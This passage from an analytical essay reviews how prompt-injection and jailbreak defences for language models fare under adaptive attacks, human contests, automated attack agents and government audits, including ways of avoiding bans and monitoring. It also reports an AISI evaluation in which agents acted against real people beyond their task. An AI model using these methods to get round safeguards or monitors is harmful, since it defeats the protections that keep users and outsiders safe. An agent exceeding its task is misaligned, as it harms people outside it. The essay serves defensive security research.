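| Type | Defences | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Add text that marks out or repeats the user's task, or discourages harmful answers |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Fine-tune the model on examples of attacks |
| Filtering | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks |
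| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden test that the attacker isn't expected to know about |

Their automated attacks all repeat the same loop of proposing text, scoring the result and revising the best attempts. The gradient attack uses the target model's parameters to choose replacement words. The reinforcement-learning attack uses the scores to train the language model that writes the attempts. The search attack keeps a varied pool of promising attempts. One language model rewrites them without further training, and another scores them from 1 to 10.

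The study tested each defence with the methods that looked most promising against it, so its results don't measure how much each level of access helps an attacker. It used the gradient attack only against RPO, where the attack succeeded on 96% of requests. Reinforcement learning, which used the model's scores but no gradients, succeeded on 98% against the same defence. It also succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The new attack bypassed Data Sentinel every time, though the defence's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

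For the other eight defences, Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 queries each. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate, and the search attack raised it to 96%. The remaining seven defences can be added to any model. The "fixed" columns show AgentDojo's standard attack text:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | User tasks completed by Gemini |
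|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeds, with or without a defence, so testing with it doesn't show whether a defence works. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many of its users' tasks.

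Nasr and colleagues summarise the prompting defences as no more robust than the undefended model. Their table roughly supports this for Gemini, but it also shows that Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini by 28 points. The choice of 80 cases alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

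### The human contest

More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. The organisers ran scenarios with and without a defence, hid the models' names and didn't tell participants that a defence might be present. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, which is far more feedback than an attacker who plants text in a stranger's inbox would get.

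Participants beat every challenge. The search attack tried 29 of the scenarios and succeeded on 69% of them, while participants collectively succeeded on all 29. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of them may have tried a scenario that the search tried once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

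The contest is good evidence that people can beat these defences, but its success rates don't reliably show how much each one helps. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% with it. A filter can't make an attack easier, so the difference must come from who submitted what, perhaps because participants reused prompts that had worked on the undefended version. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4% with MELON, so MELON may make attackers work much harder even though they eventually succeed.

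### Replies and repetitions in 2026

Two developers of StruQ and MetaSecAlign, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, have accepted the finding. Wagner had also co-written the 2018 re-test of image defences. With Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, they attacked MetaSecAlign again on a newer model:

| Attack | Undefended | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Six fixed attacks combined | 99.4% | 28.9% |
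| Basic adaptive attack | 99.0% | 5.5% |
| PISmith | 97.9% | 94.0% |

*PISmith* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker for each defence. The 5.5% success rate in the middle row shows that the basic attack was poor, because an adaptive attacker could have used the six fixed attacks instead. A developer who reported only that row could claim to have passed an adaptive test, even though the attack was weak.

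Peng and colleagues' new defence, SecOPD, trains the model to answer a request containing an injection as the original model would have answered it without one. It cut PISmith's success rate to 9.0%. They also report a success rate of 4.7% on AgentDojo, against 5.5% for MetaSecAlign, as evidence that the protection carries over to agents. That comparison uses AgentDojo's fixed attack text, and MetaSecAlign had failed against the search attack despite a similar result. The 9.0% is much better evidence of protection, but it comes from one attack that the developers ran themselves.

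Other re-tests in 2026 mostly also found that defences do worse against adaptive attacks, though the effects were smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack on each defence with the best adaptive one. On one small model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had done well against fixed attacks. On larger models, Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates of up to 71%, 95% and 96% against the same three defences. The smaller figures don't contradict the larger ones, because any attack's success rate is only a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve.

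Developers' own adaptive tests are still inadequate, as they were in 2020. JBShield's developers reported that adaptive attacks never succeeded against their jailbreak detector, but they did not fully describe the attack or release its code. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) confirmed that a standard attack failed, then introduced one that targets the two signals the detector measures.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This filter had an unusually well-defined task, because the developer knew exactly which secrets to look for.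 Filtering harmful answers is harder because nobody can list them all in advance.

### Which defences get re-tested

A successful attack shows that a particular defence can be broken, however researchers chose it, but what it implies about other defences depends on that choice. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences in the 2020 study to illustrate ideas, not at random. With a random sample, thirteen failures would imply, with 95% confidence, that attackers can beat at least 79% of all such defences. If researchers instead pick defences that look breakable, they could break every one even if many others are sound. The 2018 study supports a broader conclusion, because it covered every defence of its kind at one conference and reported the two that held up.

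Publication habits probably add to the problem. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers seldom regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so papers tend to report breaking eight or more at once. A team that tries to break a defence and fails has even less to publish. A lack of working code also limits which defences can be re-tested. The same researchers found 211 sufficiently different image defences with public code, but could get only 46 to run.

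The twelve language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues tested did not include designs such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. They left these out because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and they add that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. Both points are fair, but a study in which every defence failed had therefore excluded the type most likely to succeed. Five of the study's 14 authors had also helped develop CaMeL, so an outside test would be more convincing.

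*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for such a re-test. The attacker knows the defence's rules and can also try to trick the user into approving an action. The evaluator records how often the defence requests approval, since users who are asked constantly will get into the habit of clicking yes.

### A fixed suite or a tailored attack

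A platform that runs a fixed suite of attacks treats every defence alike, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they re-tested, and on two of those it only partly succeeded where a tailored attack succeeded completely. It couldn't be used on detectors. RobustBench deals with this through entry rules that exclude many of the defences a fixed suite handles badly.

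Attacks tailored to each defence are stronger, but they make a ranking of defences hard to justify. Suppose a researcher spends two weeks attacking defence A and an afternoon on defence B, and leaves A with 20% accuracy and B with 40%. B may be the better defence, or it may have scored higher because the researcher spent less time attacking it. For similar reasons, Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to compare their attack success rates across defences.

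A platform can still keep everything except the attack constant. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines its attacks separately for each defence, carrying nothing over between defences. It also runs non-adaptive and transfer attackers, which shows how much of an attack's success comes from adapting. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) keeps 21 scenarios, the attacking models and the scoring constant while the attacker responds to each defence over several rounds. In the first round alone, attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time.

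A common budget would allow the same number of queries or the same computation against each defence, but it could hide a defence's weakness. The attack on k-winners-take-all used 2 million gradients per image, or about 4 million forward and backward passes, while AttackBench stops at 2,000. Under that limit, k-winners-take-all might have kept a respectable score despite having almost no robustness. Athalye and colleagues reject tight limits on computation, arguing that a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

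Query limits are easier to justify when a real service would impose them. On Gemini, successful searches needed a median of 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard, a difference that matters if the service closes accounts after 20 suspicious requests. But query limits do not restrict the attacker's ingenuity, which most of the re-tests depended on.

A fixed suite of attacks with open challenges gives every defence a minimum test and lets outsiders add stronger attacks, as RobustBench does with its column for the lowest known accuracy. But outsiders choose which defences to attack, so obscure ones may be neglected. The contest partly solved this by offering $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, so that breaking an obscure defence earned as much as breaking a famous one. Nasr and colleagues also ask developers to publish their code and make it easy for people to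 try attacks by hand.

Automated adaptive attackers look the most promising, because a platform can standardise the method even though the attacks differ. For example, anyone can use the same procedure to train a PISmith attacker against a new defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) did something similar with five models and two defences. One defence did better on most of the models. The other did better on Phi-4-reasoning but made the model somewhat less useful, and neither protected Gemma-4-E4B.

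In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that no automated tool would ever be able to test defences comprehensively. Language models have weakened that claim. *AutoAdvExBench* gives an AI agent a defence's code and asks it to write the attack, counting a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half the normal level. In the paper's final version, a group of agents using 2025 models broke 87% of defences rewritten as teaching exercises and 37% of those in researchers' original code. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had an agent invent new white-box attacks on language models, and these attacks beat more than 30 existing methods. Against one safety model, the new attacks succeeded on up to 40% of harmful requests, compared with 10% at most for the older ones.

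An automated attacker also becomes a fixed target once developers can train defences against it, so a platform would have to keep replacing the attacker and re-test old defences against each new one. This may be affordable, since the agents in the first version of *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, or roughly $38 to $280 for all 75, excluding the cost of the graphics card.

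## Access in deployed systems and in outside safety tests

In the re-tests that most lowered defences' measured robustness, attackers had plenty of computing power, a description of the defence and often the model's gradients or scores. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers of deployed systems use much simpler methods, and that companies have therefore not made adversarial examples a priority.

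A paper by Apruzzese and colleagues grew out of a 2022 research seminar where several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then studied a phishing detector, a spam filter and an evasion contest.

### Three cases from industry

A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a deep-learning detector that recognises phishing pages by their appearance. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Among the rest, the researchers found deliberate tricks, such as blurred logos and patterned backgrounds, which they note have been known for decades.

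This sample contains pages near the detector's decision boundary, where an attacker who stops at the smallest successful change would end up. It could therefore have missed gradient attacks that continued until the detector confidently called the page harmless. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) instead describes the 9,000 pages as ones the detector missed, which would make this gap smaller. Either way, a finished page seldom shows how it was made, and Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

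The second case is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including repeated queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict combines several layers and takes time to arrive, so a spammer may never learn what caused a rejection. The spammer can send many messages but gets little usable feedback, and so has close to the same access as an attacker who can't make queries. If each verdict took a day, a random search that needed 10,000 verdicts in sequence would take about 27 years.

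In the third case, a 2021 contest, teams altered phishing pages to get past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their expertise in the field. Ranking these two teams by speed would reverse their order, so Apruzzese and colleagues call query counts an oversimplified measure of the resources an attack requires. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that they found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money and none counted people's time.

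A phisher also has to fool whoever opens the page. Yuan and colleagues asked 470 people to judge screenshots of real and fake websites. Three of the four kinds of change the researchers made left phishing pages about as convincing as before, but added typos made them easier to spot. Real phishing pages that had got past the company's detector were also easier to spot than ordinary ones. An attack success rate measured on the detector alone would count each page that got past it as a complete success.

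### Why test with access that attackers lack

The main reply is that an attacker's access can change after the test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that models can leak, as the image generator Stable Diffusion did, and that developers publish others, such as Llama-2, on purpose. Attackers normally have white-box access to safeguards built into an open model. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

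Attackers may also improve, and Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence has to withstand attacks nobody has developed yet. An attacker who can't compute the target's gradients may have other methods. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on an open model and then transferred to those systems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who searches in much the same way as a gradient attack but picks the candidate changes at random.

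*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes the opposite view for network intrusion detectors, which monitor traffic for signs of hacking. Outsiders can't see these models' gradients, and companies don't design them to answer outsiders' queries. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks use a lot of resources and bring little benefit. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

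The right test therefore depends on where the model runs. For an open model, the white-box result matters most. For a detector that stays on a company's servers, the evaluator should prioritise the result for an attacker with limited access and use the white-box result to estimate how much protection a leak would remove.

### What a commercial interface allows

Hosted language models fall between these two cases, since outsiders can query them but can't download them. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists changes to the interface through which developers use the company's models. Several of them affect what an attacker can do:

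| Feature in 2026 | What it means for an attacker |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra doesn't return token probabilities | Only the finished output is visible, as in a hard-label attack |
| Developers can request moderation scores for the prompt and the answer | Scores are available, but from a separate classifier |
| Usage tiers set monthly limits, and each model has rate limits | The query budget depends on time and spending |
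| Traffic that rises too quickly can trigger an error | Sending many queries at once may fail |
| Monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's agent work can stop a conversation for review | An attempt may end before the budget runs out |
| Some cybersecurity and biology models require approval | Most people can't query them at all |

None of these features gives an attacker any training data, so the attacker's position on those axes depends on what they have collected elsewhere.

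The same model can be grey-box under one setting and black-box under another. In a January 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer wrote that those models didn't support token probabilities for reasoning output, so the developer switched reasoning off to get them. Reporting only the model's name in an evaluation would therefore leave the access level unclear.

Moderation scores could help an attacker reword a request until it looks harmless. How much they help depends on how closely the classifier that produces them resembles the safeguards that block requests. If the two differ, the classifier is only a surrogate model for those safeguards.

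Price does little to deter attackers. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates, 10,000 queries, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, cost $70, and the same queries cost $3.50 on the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Rate limits and the risk of losing an account probably matter more than price.

A query budget should also specify whether it counts requests or questions. OpenAI's service for quick, structured answers accepts up to 400 questions in one request, so a limit of 1,000 requests could allow 400,000 questions.

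Some of the limits affect evaluators as much as attackers. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, so evaluators can't set it to 1 as Luo and Han did when they compared repeated attempts. OpenAI's model name "chat-latest" always points to a recent ChatGPT model, and OpenAI changed that model three times between late May and early October. A long-running comparison that used this name could test different defences on different models.

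### The tester's access

A tester's access determines how much a test can reveal, and it need not match the attacker's access, which is part of the threat. A safeguard that holds against a tester with more access than the attacker should also hold against the attacker, given the same skill, time and number of attempts. The attacker might still fail where such a tester succeeds.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, even of a system that the public will only query. They use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box much as Hong and colleagues do, except that their white-box auditor can also fine-tune the model. They add *outside-the-box* access to information about development and deployment, such as documentation, training data and internal test results.

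One argument against relying on queries alone is that there are far too many possible inputs to test. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule failures out without further assumptions. The auditor also has to guess which inputs matter, and a developer who knows the test questions could correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Queries alone also don't let an auditor study a filter separately from the model behind it, so the auditor might credit the model with refusals that came from the filter.

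White-box access lets an auditor run gradient attacks and examine the model's internal activations. By fine-tuning the model, an auditor can check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safeguards. Documentation helps auditors choose tests, and access to training data helps them investigate possible poisoning.

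For language models, gradient attacks are the least convincing reason to give auditors deeper access. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that text is hard to optimise with gradients and that some black-box attacks are competitive. In PromptSecurity's experiments, the gradient attack was the weakest of the four white-box methods, although a small search budget may explain that. Fine-tuning and separate tests of each safeguard are better reasons, because an auditor can't replace either with more queries.

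*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box results reflect how the system behaves in practice, the same method works on any kind of model, and the risks are lower than with deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access. Its position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since an auditor who finds a weakness inside the model can check through the ordinary interface whether users could exploit it.

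### Security and confidentiality

Developers worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or a model, and leaking a model could also make it easier to misuse. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection.

The technical option is an interface through which auditors run white-box tests on the developer's servers without copying the parameters. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. The physical option is to bring auditors to a secure site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it sends its more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities. Legal protections include confidentiality agreements and the conflict-of-interest rules that already apply to financial auditors.

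They argue that these measures could reduce the risk of a leak to about the level a company already accepts from its own staff. But they also say that building a secure and flexible interface is an unsolved research problem. Some internal values, such as the products of weights and activations, might let an auditor reconstruct the parameters, so withholding only the weights may not be enough.

A test can also harm people outside the company. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, beyond the task they were given. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the agents had internet access because an attacker would have the same tools. This access made the test more realistic but also exposed outsiders to it. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber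 tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, then said on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluations.

### What government testers received

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside audits of leading commercial models had, to public knowledge, relied on queries and limited documentation. By September 2025 two companies described much deeper access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests by AISI and by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its American counterpart at NIST. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers work with the same two bodies:

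| | OpenAI, for AISI | Anthropic, for AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Unreleased prototypes, with some protections switched off on request | Unreleased prototypes, and versions from unprotected to fully guarded |
| Model | Versions with certain guardrails removed | Versions with certain guardrails removed |
| Internal signals | The written reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse | The classifiers' scores during testing |
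| Documents | Policy on biological misuse, details of the safeguards | Design of the safeguards, known weaknesses, detailed content rules |
| Account bans | Switched off | Not mentioned |

Under Casper and colleagues' scheme, this combines grey-box and outside-the-box access. Neither company says it provided access to parameters, gradients or fine-tuning.

According to Anthropic, the range of versions let testers first develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong safeguards. The testers found several kinds of weakness. One of their universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, led the company to redesign part of its safeguards instead of patching that one attack.

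AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses between May and August 2025. CAISI separately found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first appeared useless to an attacker. When combined with a method of hijacking the agent, they worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

OpenAI states that real attackers would not have the same tools, information or freedom from bans as AISI's testers. Late in the work, AISI's universal attacks needed sophisticated methods and set off many warnings during development. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably have caught a malicious user and led to a ban. This is plausible, but the tests couldn't measure it because bans were switched off. An attacker might try to avoid a ban by spreading the work over many accounts or practising on another model first.

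The public evidence also comes mostly from the companies whose products were tested. NIST and the AI Security Institute confirm in short notices that the work took place and refer readers to the companies' posts for details. There are good reasons to withhold a working attack, but the companies also chose which findings to describe and did not publish the hours spent or the number of failed attempts. Readers therefore can't tell whose safeguards are stronger by comparing more than a dozen reports from one project with a handful of examples from another.

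These reports can show that a weakness existed and that testers with deep access found it. Anthropic also says that deeper access made the testing more effective. That is likely, but the testers were also experts who worked for months and spoke to the developers daily at critical times. Neither company reports a comparison that isolates the effect of access. To make one, a company could divide similar testers at random into two groups, give one ordinary user accounts and the other the scores and documents, and allow both the same hours on the same safeguards.

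Access of this kind is also voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The stated aim was to secure American systems first, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). In October, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) carried a report that the administration had dropped the request. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and notes that AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Politics and the companies' consent therefore partly determine which models receive a deep outside test and whether that happens before release, so the tested models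 are not a representative sample.
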